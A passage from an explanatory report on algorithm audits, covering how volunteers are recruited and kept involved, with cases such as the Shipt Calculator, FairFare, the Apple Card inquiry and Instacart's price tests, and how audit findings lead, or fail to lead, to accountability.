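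When a possible harm falls mainly on one group, or judges differ in knowledge that matters to the question, the auditor should report results by group. In the invented example, the auditor would report that all three members and one of the seven other judges considered the joke harmful. The company may still argue about whether to act, but it cannot dismiss the members' answers as labelling errors.

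The auditor should choose the groups before looking at the labels, to avoid selecting a split that arose by chance. Three members are too few to represent a whole group. If 30 randomly chosen members all called the joke harmful, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of the group would disagree. Small groups also create a privacy risk, since publishing the answers of the only two disabled participants may reveal who said what.

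When nobody knows in advance which differences between judges will matter, or there is no good reason to favour one group's view, it is most honest to publish the full distribution of answers. In the ratings that Jackson and colleagues collected, the housing system and a system for predicting forest fires had the same average risk, 3.86, but the standard deviation was 0.77 for housing and 1.16 for forest fires. Readers who saw only the averages would miss that people disagreed much more about the forest fire system.

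Deliberation is most useful when people may have misread the instructions or lack relevant knowledge. The teachers who saw nothing wrong with the pineapple puzzle might have changed their minds after hearing about the plantations, or might have explained why it still didn't bother them. Organisers should collect individual answers before the discussion, because a confident or senior person can sway it, and report the answers from both before and after. If people still disagree once they have the same information, as the IndieLabel participants might have done over the slur, the auditor should publish both positions with their reasons and say who holds each one.

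## Recruiting and keeping a community involved

Mobilisation means getting people to take part in an audit and to act together on its findings. Vecchione and colleagues expected community-led audits to do this far better than researcher-led ones. Testing this requires measuring mobilisation, and there are at least four ways to do so, which can produce different results for the same audit.

Reach, the number of people who join or hear about the audit, is the easiest outcome to count. Retention is the share who still contribute after a fixed period. Skills are what participants can do after the audit that they could not do before, which an organiser can test by giving them a new system to audit without help. Organisational strength includes, for example, whether a union gains members, tools or allies. Measuring the audit's effect on this requires a comparison with a similar group that did no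 audit, because a union in a pay dispute may grow anyway.

If an audit loses 10% of its remaining volunteers each week, only 28% are left after 12 weeks (0.9¹²), so an organiser who needs 50 people at the end has to start with about 177.

### The study of 17,984 tweets

Li and colleagues measured participation in four audits by Twitter users. They collected 17,984 tweets about Twitter's image cropping, ImageNet Roulette, the Apple Card and Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as 18th-century European paintings. Users had noticed that Portrait AI made people of colour look white.

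The cropping tests drew 10,160 people, compared with 2,286 for ImageNet Roulette, 1,687 for the Apple Card and 1,226 for Portrait AI. In each case, 86% to 94% of participants posted only once. Three cases had a burst of activity and then a long tail. Three days after the first cropping tweet, users posted 3,378 tweets in one day, or 30% of the tweets collected over ten weeks. Portrait AI never had a burst, and its busiest day, eight months after the first complaint, had 102 tweets.

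Li and colleagues suggest that the participants formed small, temporary communities. That may be true of the cropping tests, which had some long threads. In the other three cases the average conversation had fewer than 1.3 tweets, so most people were posting alone.

The researchers also sorted tweets by the role they played in the audit. They labelled 1,800 by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest, giving each tweet at most one role.

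| Role | What the tweet does | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesising | Suggests a cause or a way to test for one | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Evidence collection | Gives a test result or personal experience | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Amplification | Spreads information, often by linking to news or tagging people | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
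| Contextualisation | Connects the case to wider social or technical issues | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Escalation | Reacts emotionally | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

The classifier matched the human labels on 88% of tweets, so the smallest shares, such as the 0.1% for ImageNet Roulette (about four tweets), are unreliable. The evidence shares are also too high, because many Portrait AI users were showing off their portraits.

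### Did the outrage bring the response?

Li and colleagues conclude that amplification and escalation "seem to be especially critical" for raising awareness and getting a response. Their figures seem consistent with this. The two roles made up 85% of the tweets about Apple Card, 74% for cropping, 44% for ImageNet Roulette and 26% for Portrait AI. Portrait AI had the lowest share and is also the only case in which the people responsible did little, adding an apology to the app's description and a promise to fix the problem.

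But Portrait AI also had the fewest participants, very little press coverage and no celebrities, and any of these could explain the weak response. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. Li and colleagues also chose cases that had become prominent, so their sample leaves out audits that provoked a lot of anger but never became prominent. If there are many of those, outrage is less useful than these four cases suggest.

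The order of events is another problem. Hansson posted his complaint about the Apple Card on 7 November 2019, New York's financial regulator announced its inquiry on 9 November, and the tweets peaked on 11 November. Many amplification tweets linked to news articles, so part of that 85% was probably people sharing news of the response. In the cropping case, Li and colleagues say that Twitter apologised on the day of the first tweet, but the newspaper article they cite appeared three days later, on the busiest day for tweets. If the earlier date is right, most of the anger came after the apology.

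A few well-known people may also have mattered more than thousands of ordinary users. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak backed Hansson's complaint, and the ten accounts with the most likes and retweets in that case had a median of about 123,000 followers. Across the four cases, 34 of the 40 accounts that got the most engagement had more than 1,000 followers, compared with 23 of the 40 that posted most often.

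Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results are descriptive and cannot establish causes. A better test would follow many complaints from the start, including ones that people soon forgot, and count only tweets posted before anyone in charge responded.

### The Shipt Calculator

Organised workers have used audits differently. Shipt, a US grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target, used to pay its workers $5 an order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods. In 2020 it replaced this with an algorithm whose formula it did not publish. Many workers suspected a pay cut and sent screenshots of their pay records to organisers, who spent hours typing the figures into a spreadsheet.

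*Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the Shipt Calculator, which the researchers built with worker-organisers and the non-profit Coworker.org. Workers texted their screenshots to a phone number, and software read the figures. The organisers preferred this to a website because many workers had no desktop computer. By October 2020, 201 workers had sent in data on 5,684 orders.

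After sending ten orders, a worker could text PAY to learn how many of them Shipt had paid under the new formula and what the old formula would have paid. Texting TIPS gave the worker's average tip, and METRO gave average pay in the area if enough other workers there had registered. The organisers could not have offered this individual feedback with their spreadsheet.

The final analysis covered 140 workers. The new algorithm paid $0.57 more per order on average, but 41% of the workers earned less than they would have under the old formula. Because that formula was public, the researchers could calculate what each order would have paid before the change. The software sometimes dropped a digit, turning $16 into $6, which would look like a pay cut. To prevent this, the researchers removed orders whose figures did not add up. The results are strong evidence that the change cut some workers'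 pay.

The pay data that Shipt workers contributed are much weaker evidence about the company's workforce of roughly 200,000 than about the contributors themselves, because organisers recruited contributors through social media and workers' forums. *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (Coworker.org, 2020) nevertheless makes the wider claim in its title.

Coworker.org published the results alongside the workers' plans for a three-day boycott and demonstrations at both companies' headquarters. The Calculator supplied evidence to people who were already organising. Marketplace's *An algorithm determines gig workers’ pay — and they don’t like it* (2020) shows that some workers were already protesting in July, the month the tool launched. The organiser Willy Solis, quoted in Modern Retail's *Shipt shoppers are the latest entrants in the growing gig workers rights*,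 said that working with another group, the Gig Workers Collective, had been "a tremendous boost" and had helped with strategy.

Retention was modest. Of the contributors, 47% sent everything on a single day, but they sent about as many orders as the others, and the average across the final sample was 38. One batch of pay records is far more useful to an audit than one angry tweet, so an organiser who can collect everything in one sitting has less need to keep people coming back.

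### FairFare

In *FairFare* (2025), Calacci, Rao and colleagues worked with a union of ride-share drivers in Colorado. A bill to make ride-share companies more open about pay had failed in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could quote internal data. The union wanted its own figures on Uber's share of each fare.

The researchers first proposed a sign in each car asking passengers to scan a code and enter what they had paid. Drivers objected that passengers might complain and that Uber could then lock the drivers out of the app. The team switched to Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves payment records once a driver logs in.

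The union recruited 45 drivers through its email list, a WhatsApp group and visits to the airport, and they supplied records of 76,625 rides. Each driver answered a short survey and then saw Uber's average, highest and lowest share of their own fares. Drivers had guessed that Uber kept 55% on average and thought 21% would be fair. The true figure for those surveyed was 33%, and across all rides it was 30%. The 30% figure is probably a little high, because the researchers left out rides on which Uber had lost money.

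Such a low average was awkward for the union. Calacci and colleagues say that extreme examples, such as rides on which Uber kept 80% or more, were often more useful in advocacy, and that when the figures did not support organisers' arguments, the organisers looked for ways to produce data that did. More Perfect Union had publicised early results in which Uber's most common share was 53% when surge pricing raised fares at busy times, and 46% otherwise. In the paper, these figures are 39% and 27%. Dramatic early results may help recruitment, but organisers who use them have to be ready to correct them in public.

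In June 2024 Colorado's governor signed a law requiring companies to show drivers what the passenger paid and what the driver received for each trip. In a single 45-minute interview, two union officers said FairFare's data had given them "a clearer picture of what to debate". Both planned to go on working with the researchers, and one was also a part-time organiser for the union. Calacci and colleagues could not trace any wording in the law to their data, but in the abstract of their 2025 preprint they reported that FairFare had helped influence the bill's language and passage. In the abstract of the journal version, *FairFare* (2026), Calacci, Rao and colleagues mention only "state-level advocacy", which the evidence supports better.

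The project has since spread beyond Colorado, and over 500 drivers across the country had joined by late November 2024, helped by a news organisation's campaign. Schwarz (2025), in *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*, reports a total of four million rides from more than a thousand accounts.

### What volunteers give up

Volunteers usually work unpaid, and some of that work is wasted. In the Instacart audit, more than half of the people who submitted data contributed nothing to the final results. Data collection can also be dangerous. Drivers in Colorado first wanted to study bonus offers, but they would have had to take a screenshot within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving.

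People who test a system for harmful outputs are exposed to those outputs. Users of ImageNet Roulette mostly uploaded pictures of themselves, and some got racist or sexist labels back. People testing Twitter's image cropping more often used photos of celebrities and politicians, which made the results easier to compare and less personally insulting to the testers. Organisers can suggest using photos of public figures where the system allows it.

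Volunteers give up some privacy when they share their records. Trip data shows where and when a driver works, and the pay records of someone who works only for Shipt show their whole income. FairFare keeps names separate from trips and lets drivers delete their data. Drivers still have to trust both Argyle and the researchers, and a court order might let Uber learn who took part.

The most serious risk for workers is retaliation, since a company that deactivates a driver takes away their income. An account run by Shipt workers complained on Twitter that Shipt had removed critics from groups it controlled, though this is a single complaint from one side. Customers can also take a risk by testing a system. For example, anyone who wanted to test the Apple Card had to apply for one, which could affect their credit rating.

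### Pay, incentives and trust

There is little evidence about which rewards work. Calacci and Pentland offered personal pay statistics partly as an incentive, but did not test whether the statistics attracted anyone or record how often workers asked for them. Li and colleagues recommend bounties for experts and quick, easy tasks for everyone else, but did not test these ideas either.

*FareShare* (2026) reports 178 sign-ups in three months for a tool built after FairFare, which recruited 45 drivers in Colorado over about 18 months. The newer tool estimates the wages drivers lose when they are wrongfully deactivated, for which Seattle drivers can claim compensation if they can show their earnings for the previous 12 weeks. Rao, Dalal and colleagues, who built it with Washington State's largest ride-share union, report in an earlier version of the paper (2025) that it could cut the calculation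 time by more than 95%. The prospect of winning back lost pay probably helped recruitment, but the comparison is rough because the two unions may also have differed in size and in how hard they recruited. An organiser could learn more by offering a payment to a random half of the people invited and a personal report to the other half, then counting who joins and who returns.

Payment also does little for people who distrust the project. The Markup paid its Citizen Browser panel, but many people it approached refused because of the software or privacy concerns. A Colorado organiser said some drivers stayed wary "no matter how many times we say to download this". Calacci and colleagues believe the union's involvement increased trust, but it also made the project dependent on the union's reputation and resources.

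Companies that invite users to audit their products have similar trouble. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*. The practitioners found it hard to recruit and reward people with the relevant background, and they faced internal worries about publicity, privacy and the law. Five wanted users' own words to persuade colleagues that a problem was worth fixing. Three of the 12 did not have fairness work as part of their official job. Users who volunteer for such an audit may therefore be helping an employee who has little power to act on the findings.

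### Can researcher-led audits mobilise people too?

Researcher-led audits can reach people. More than three times as many people installed Mozilla's RegretsReporter as tweeted about Twitter's cropping. But few of those who installed it ever sent a report, so it had the same problem as the organic audits: many participants did very little.

They can also supply campaigns with evidence, as the Oxford researchers' analysis of Uber's pay did for Worker Info Exchange. The Shipt and FairFare projects were hybrids in which organisers recruited participants and researchers built the tools. In all three projects, and in the Milwaukee housing tests, people who wanted to use the results were already organised when the audit began. Having such a group may affect what happens after an audit more than who controls its design, but these are only a few cases, and all of them had one.

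### Does taking part build lasting capacity?

The strongest evidence of lasting capacity would be a second audit that the group ran after the researchers had left. Calacci and Pentland hoped that worker groups would reuse the Shipt Calculator in this way. By 2022 no group had adopted it without researchers, and Calacci and Pentland thought the need for someone with computing skills was a large obstacle. FairFare has lasted longer, but in 2025 its researchers still maintained it and wrote the reports. The organisers wanted to do their own research, such as comparing drivers' pay in states with and without new laws.

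Evidence on individual skills is also limited. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 45 people audit an image generator over three weeks. They report that their tool increased participants' awareness and understanding of AI harms, but this does not show that participants could run an audit by themselves. In earlier sessions, 10 of the 11 participants needed explicit instructions before they drew on their own experiences and identities. Organisers who value a community's experience should therefore ask participants directly to draw on it.

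Some projects have left organisations with something they can use. Binns and colleagues built a tool for Worker Info Exchange that lets staff without technical training turn a driver's disorganised Uber files into readable tables. Staff can keep using it for new drivers, at least until Uber changes the file format and somebody has to update the code.

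## Turning findings into public accountability

Sound evidence and committed volunteers do not oblige a company to act. Accountability takes five steps: auditors publish a finding, someone establishes which organisation is responsible, that organisation has to answer, something changes, and someone checks the change. News reports often cover the first four steps but leave out the final check.

Organic audits can get through the early steps in days if they attract attention, but they often fail at the fourth because nobody is responsible for saying what should change. Li and colleagues note that none of the four Twitter audits they studied produced specific recommendations, so the companies could choose their own remedies. An organised community group usually has clear demands but may lack the power to get an answer. Researcher-led audits can fail at the second step, if the design cannot identify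 an offender, or at the third, if the company ignores the paper. They should do better at the fifth, since researchers can repeat a written protocol. These are impressions from a small number of well-known cases, because nobody seems to have counted the failures.

### The Apple Card inquiry

Apple advertised its card as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman Sachs decided who got credit and how much. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019) recalls in *About the Apple Card* that representatives told her "It's just the algorithm" when she complained about her limit, a twentieth of her husband's. She had no legal right to a better answer, because US law requires lenders to explain a refusal but not a low limit.

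The complaint was very weak statistical evidence. Even a fair lender will give many couples different limits, and the people who speak up are those surprised by their results. A reporter for Fortune (2019) asked her husband to apply, and he got a limit of $7,500. Hers was $20,000, although their credit scores were almost identical. One such couple is not enough to conclude that the card discriminated against men.

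The complaint was still reasonable, because Goldman Sachs held the evidence that could settle it. A regulator that waited for outsiders to prove discrimination would rarely open a case. It can weigh the resources an inquiry would need against the chance of finding discrimination and the number of people affected. Even a one in ten chance that a lender is treating women unfairly could justify an inquiry if hundreds of thousands of people have applied. Investigating Goldman Sachs also required fairly few resources, because New York's Department of Financial Services already supervised the bank and had a unit that regularly tests lenders for discrimination.

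The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) appeared 16 months after the first tweet. Investigators read several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants, and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch in August 2019 and the first complaints. They used regression, a statistical method, to compare men and women with similar incomes, debts and credit histories. These men and women had similar outcomes, and the department found no unlawful discrimination, deliberate or not.

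The department also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. In every case the bank identified lawful factors such as credit score, debt or missed payments. Many couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal limits, but sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other just one. The card did not allow a second user on an account, so spouses who both wanted to use it had to apply separately, which probably made it more common for couples to compare their limits.

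The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Goldman Sachs had made new customers wait six months before they could appeal against their limit, and the rush to launch the card had left it unprepared for surprised applicants. Within days of the complaints, the bank dropped the waiting period and raised the limits of Jamie Heinemeier Hansson and Steve Wozniak's wife to match their husbands'. Apple later explained on its website how the bank sets credit terms. In June 2020 the companies also started a programme that told some rejected applicants how to qualify. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had succeeded.

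### Objections to the regulator's test

Comparing men and women with similar credit records can hide the effect of differences in the records themselves. Suppose a bank offers a $10,000 credit limit to applicants with a mortgage in their own name and $5,000 to everyone else. If 60% of men and 40% of women have such a mortgage, men's limits average $8,000 and women's $7,000. A regression that controls for mortgages will find no difference between the sexes, because the bank treats men and women with the same record alike.

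Which comparison matters depends partly on the law. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) explains that US discrimination law often compares outcomes regardless of intent, and that leaving gender out of a model does not make it unbiased. MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) argues that a lender could reduce bias by taking gender into account, which US law forbids. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) describes a very lenient reading of the law, under which a model counts as fair if it predicts something the lender legitimately needs to know and its inputs are not protected traits or stand-ins for them. The department acknowledged that ordinary credit data reflect past discrimination and that lawful scoring can perpetuate it.

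The journalist Liz O'Sullivan, whom Li and colleagues quote, wrote that the department's work "fell far short" of what modern algorithm auditors expect. She also had no doubt that the card discriminated, as she believed all credit scoring does, but the quoted passage contains no data to support this. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) argues instead that regression was sufficient for fairly simple lending decisions like these, although more complex systems often need other methods.

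The department published so little that it is hard to judge between them. Its report does not list the variables in the regression, give the size of any difference, or explain how investigators knew applicants' sex, which Goldman Sachs said it did not collect. If they inferred it from first names, as US regulators often do, their mistakes would have made any gap look smaller. With equal numbers of men and women and 5% of each misclassified, a true gap of $1,000 would appear as $900.

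In January 2022 one of Li's co-authors asked for the applicants' data. The department refused that June, citing harm to Goldman Sachs's competitive position, the confidentiality of its investigations, and applicants' privacy. Those may be good reasons to withhold individual records, but the department could have published the average limits for men and women, before and after adjustment, without identifying anybody. The department's finding is good evidence that the bank did not treat equally qualified women worse, but we can't tell from it whether women got less credit overall.

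A viral complaint is also an unreliable guide to where a company does most harm. In November 2019 the Office of Senator Warren (2019) wrote to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) about the discrimination complaints. The CFPB later penalised both companies for other conduct. *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* describes wrongful charges, mishandled disputes and damaged credit reports, and says that the companies' practices affected hundreds of thousands of cardholders.

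### Thirteen days at Instacart

The Instacart audit brought a faster change. Its organisers published their results on 9 December 2025, and on 22 December Instacart ended price tests of individual items on its platform. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the FTC in those two weeks. Reuters reported on 17 December that the FTC was investigating.

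Instacart ended its price tests but still lets shops and brands test different promotions and discounts, which can also leave two customers paying different amounts. It had offered price testing since 2023 and declined to say how many customers this had affected, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). In the same month that it ended the tests, Instacart also agreed to refund customers $60 million in a settlement over delivery charges and subscriptions, not the price tests.

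Some of the audit's weaker claims reached legislators too. A letter from the Office of Senator Klobuchar (2025) to the FTC quotes the auditors' conclusion that such practices "increase prices for American families". The auditors had no prices from before the tests, so they could not have known whether the practices increased them.

Much of the official response has focused on the use of personal data to set prices. The auditors found that Instacart's prices varied, but not that it used personal data to set them. On the day of publication, Senator Ruben Gallego announced the One Fair Price Act, a bill to stop companies using personal data to set individual prices. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on the same subject. As the House Oversight Committee (2026) explains in a letter asking for a briefing, a company might be breaking the law if it uses personal data to set a price without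 disclosing this, when customers would not expect it. If Instacart assigned its prices at random, as it says, it is not clear that either the bill or the policy would have stopped it.

A New York law requiring companies to disclose when they use personal data to set prices took effect a month before the audit appeared. In January 2026 the state's attorney general asked Instacart for information about its pricing and complained that the company's disclosures were buried in fine print.

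In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber, Target and Walmart, to explain how they set prices and, in some cases, gig workers' pay. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that each company has 45 days to reply and that the FTC can ask a court to compel an answer. The inquiry is a market study, not a finding that any of the nine broke the law. But the replies should describe the data and procedures used to set each price, which volunteers cannot see by comparing screenshots.

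Groundwork Collaborative's *Groundwork’s President and CEO Reacts to FTC’s New Personalized Pricing Enforcement Proposal* (2026) links the FTC's August proposal to Groundwork's audit. The audit may well have helped, but the FTC had begun studying personalised pricing in July 2024, more than a year before the audit.

For the fifth step, Consumer Reports relied on Instacart's announcement that the tests had ended. A small repeat audit could check this. If a shop still showed 20% of customers a different price for an item, 20 people looking at once would have only about a 1% chance of all seeing the same price (0.8²⁰). They would need to try several chains, because only ten retailers were using Instacart's pricing tools at the time of the audit.

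### Uber's answer

The Uber audit led to no comparable change. Uber replied that its average share of fares was stable and that drivers' total earnings had risen. It now faces the lawsuit in Amsterdam over dynamic pay.

Writing for the Trades Union Congress, Sharp uses the findings to ask the UK government to end dynamic pay, reform employment status, and give unions collective rights to data. Of these, the government had committed only to reforming employment status when Sharp wrote. Sharp also includes the stories of 11 workers, one of whom described a 240-mile return job from Heathrow to Birmingham that paid £90.

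Collective data rights would help most with checking how a company's changes affect workers. If Uber changed its pricing, auditors would need a new subject access request from every driver to find out whether drivers were better off. A union with a right to pooled records could compare the records from before and after the change.

### Audits that did not end the argument

*Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) examines four audits and argues that people expect too much of them. Auditors hope to establish a fact that will end a dispute. In all four cases the dispute continued, because people also disagreed about what the system was for and whether anyone should use it.

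In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female, and found them less accurate for women with darker skin. None of the companies contested the results, and Microsoft and IBM promised to improve. A follow-up two years later found no significant gaps in the systems from the first audit. The original audit was researcher-led and is a rare example of one that completed all five steps. Critics then objected that more accurate face analysis could make police surveillance of minority neighbourhoods more effective, a concern that testing accuracy cannot address.

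The argument over COMPAS continued because ProPublica and Northpointe, the tool's developer, disagreed about how to measure fairness. Northpointe replied to ProPublica that comparing false positive rates was the wrong test, and that a score should mean the same thing whatever a defendant's race. Both measures sound fair, but they can conflict. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 250 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a score marks 60% of the reoffenders as high risk, and 60% of the people it marks reoffend. The score means the same thing for both groups, but it wrongly marks 40% of the people who don't reoffend in the first group and about 13% in the second.

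| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders marked high risk | 300 | 150 |
| Others marked high risk | 200 | 100 |
| Share of high-risk marks that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders marked high risk | 40% (200 of 500) | 13% (100 of 750) |

A high-risk mark is equally reliable in both groups, but people in the first group who do not reoffend are three times as likely to get one. More data would not show which measure a court should care about, or how far the difference in reoffending reflects whom the police choose to arrest.

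ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to alert police to gunshots, offered the ACLU a confidential look at its source code but no data, and the ACLU declined. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation, then took a community-centred approach and used police records. It found that over 21 months 86% of responses to alerts ended with no reported crime. A report commissioned by ShotSpotter responded that someone may have fired a gun even when officers filed no report. That is true, but the same argument could be used to dismiss almost any number of false alarms.

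Geiger and colleagues suggest that these audits succeeded because they made wider public argument possible, but almost any audit that people notice could meet that standard. All four attracted a lot of attention, so they can't show how often audits in general settle disputes. Audits probably settle narrow questions more often than broad ones. People still argue about Instacart's motives and the cost to shoppers, but they rarely dispute that customers saw different prices for the same eggs.

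### A ledger of contributions

Even when a system changes, participants may not know whether their work contributed. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a participation ledger, a machine-readable record that links each contribution to any change it led to and to a test of whether the change worked.

Suppose a wheelchair user reports that a photo tool crops wheelchairs out of pictures. The ledger gives the report a permanent identifier and records how the organisers recruited the user, what the user consented to and how much the organisers paid. The developers turn the report into a test with 200 photographs, 60 of which the current version crops badly. They change the model, link the change to the report and run the test again, and the new version crops only 8 badly. They repeat the test on every later version. If the number rises back to 40,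 anyone who can read the ledger will see that the fix has stopped working.

Mushkani adds two incentives. "Capability vouchers" would let authorised community representatives request, restrict or pause a particular feature. "Participation credits" would reward people whose tests remain useful, for example by catching an old fault that has returned.

The ledger would help most with the fifth step, which few audits reach. But it works only inside an organisation that agrees to use it. A city buying planning software could require a ledger in the contract, but Uber drivers have no such contract to negotiate. Developers could also tune a model to the 200 test photographs without helping anyone else, so the community should keep some test cases secret. The ledger also doesn't suit a demand that a city stop using a system altogether, because there is no before-and-after test to run.

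Mushkani based the design on documents about four urban planning and public space projects. These mostly described participation in narrative form, without tracing what changed as a result. A basic check showed that the data format works, but no organisation has yet tested the ledger in practice.

### Do community-led audits bring more accountability?

Vecchione and colleagues expected community-led audits to increase public accountability more than researcher-led ones. The best-known cases give a mixed picture:

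| Audit | Who controlled it | What else may explain the result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Card | Users, without an organiser | Celebrities, and a regulator with power over the bank | An inquiry and quicker appeals |
| Twitter cropping | Users, without an organiser | Heavy press coverage, and a feature Twitter could do without | Twitter removed the automatic crop |
| Portrait AI | Users, without an organiser | Little press, and apparently a single developer | An apology and a promise |
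| ImageNet Roulette | Its makers and the public | An art project with wide press coverage | ImageNet lost about 600,000 pictures |
| *Gender Shades* | Researchers | Wide press coverage, and a fault the companies could fix | More accurate systems |
| Instacart | Researchers, with volunteers | National press, and an optional service | Item price tests ended |
| Uber in the UK | Researchers and a drivers' organisation | Changes to pay would be expensive | A lawsuit, but no end to dynamic pay |
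| ShotSpotter | A legal organisation, with a community-centred approach | The company controlled the data | No direct change |

Both community-led and researcher-led audits have succeeded and failed, and other factors explain the results at least as well as who led the audit. Instacart could drop a testing service without changing how it makes most of its money, but Uber earns its share of every fare through dynamic pricing. New York could demand the records of 400,000 applicants because it regulated Goldman Sachs, while nobody seems to have had similar power over Portrait AI. Goldman Sachs also raised two women's credit limits within days, before anyone had tested whether it discriminated, and both women were married to well-known men.

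The answer also depends on what counts as success. Li and colleagues count the Apple Card audit as a success because it led to an inquiry, although the inquiry found no discrimination. By that standard, an audit can succeed even if its accusation is false, as long as a regulator investigates it. But the complaints also led the bank to make appeals easier, which helped customers whether or not the bank had discriminated.

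Researchers also seldom study campaigns that failed. Suppose people post 1,000 complaints about algorithms, ten become famous, and companies act on seven of those ten and five of the other 990. Anyone who studies only the famous ones will find a success rate of 70%, when the true rate is 1.2%. Researcher-led audits have the same problem, but forgotten papers are much easier to find and count than forgotten tweets because they remain in journals.

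These cases therefore do not show that community control brings more accountability. An organised community may still help by continuing to press for a change after news coverage has stopped, as the drivers' organisation has done with Uber.

### Who holds the auditors to account

Researchers can be too close to the company they audit. Pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games, funded an audit by the computer scientist Christo Wilson and colleagues. The arrangement was unusually open, because the researchers had access to the company's source code and data and were free to publish their contract and budget. But Pymetrics helped set the scope, and its staff co-wrote the paper.

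The auditors checked that Pymetrics applied the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which each group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. They compared sexes and ethnic groups separately but not in combination. Suppose four groups are of equal size, and 50% of white men, white women and Black men pass, but only 35% of Black women do. Women's pass rate is then 42.5%, which is 85% of men's, and Black applicants' rate is likewise 85% of white applicants'. The test meets the rule in both comparisons, although Black women pass at only 70% of the rate of every other group.

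Pymetrics afterwards advertised that it had been independently audited. Other researchers objected, and the conference that published the paper introduced rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. It also added a notice that it does not endorse any product.

Geiger and colleagues say the case influenced *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. They summarize its recommendations as accreditation for auditors, mandatory disclosure, a way to report harms, and a bigger role for the people affected. Accreditation might keep out careless or compromised firms, but it could also exclude volunteer groups that cannot afford the process.

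Independent auditors may still depend on the company for their data. In *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing*, Hacohen (2023) warns that approval from such auditors can give false reassurance, and suggests that regulators compare the company's data with records from users. In the Apple Card inquiry, for instance, the department could have asked a few hundred cardholders for their credit limits and checked those limits against the bank's file. The cardholders would not need to be a representative sample, because even a few mismatches would be a reason to investigate the file.

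User-based audits do not rely on the platform, and Hacohen also calls them impartial for that reason, but users have interests of their own. An organic audit also has nobody in charge to correct mistakes. Some Twitter users kept accusing the Apple Card of gender bias after the regulator had reported. They may have had good reasons to doubt the regulator's test, but nobody was responsible for weighing the new evidence or withdrawing the original claim.

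An organised group has leaders who can issue corrections, but its members may prefer a damaging figure to an accurate one. To guard against this, the group can choose an outside statistician before the audit begins and agree that this person will see all the data and publish an assessment whatever the result. The same safeguard would suit researchers just as well.

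## Combining community and researcher control

Vecchione and colleagues suggested that researchers could use a community's findings to decide where to probe. This is one of at least four ways to run a hybrid audit.

| Design | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The community searches, then researchers measure | The community's eye for unexpected harms, and a sound estimate of one of them | Speed, and most of the problems people reported |
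| Volunteers follow the researchers' protocol | Comparable records from real users | The community's choice of question |
| A panel runs beside an open reporting channel | A rate, and early warning of new harms | Money, because the organisers run two systems |
| Researchers work inside a community organisation | Questions that matter to the people affected, and their trust | Distance from one side of the dispute |

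### The community searches, then researchers measure

Suppose a city uses a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit, and a migrants' association hears that the chatbot gives bad advice. The association opens an online form and receives 600 reports in a month. Volunteers and researchers sort them together. They find 250 wrong statements about eligibility, 160 answers that sent people to the wrong office, 110 refusals to answer, and 80 reports that fit none of these categories. Most of the people who were misinformed about eligibility write English as a second language.

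The team cannot confirm from the reports that the chatbot treats second-language speakers worse. The association sent the form to its own members, so most reports on any subject would come from second-language speakers. The team also noticed this pattern after looking at many others, so it may have appeared by chance, as some results in Twitter's bias bounty may have. The team could search for patterns in a random half of the reports and check them in the other half. This would protect against chance patterns, but not against the bias in who reports, which affects both halves.

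The team therefore needs new cases. They write down one hypothesis, that the chatbot makes more eligibility errors when second-language speakers ask. New volunteers ask it questions on topics drawn at random from the benefit rules and send a screenshot of every answer, right or wrong. A benefits adviser marks the answers without seeing who asked or how they worded the question.

The number of answers they need depends on the difference they want to detect. Suppose the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time for first-language speakers and 13% of the time for the others. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a rule simple enough to memorise:

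n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of usable cases in each group, p is the average of the two rates, and d is the difference between them. With n usable cases in each group, a test at the usual 5% significance level has about an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting the difference.

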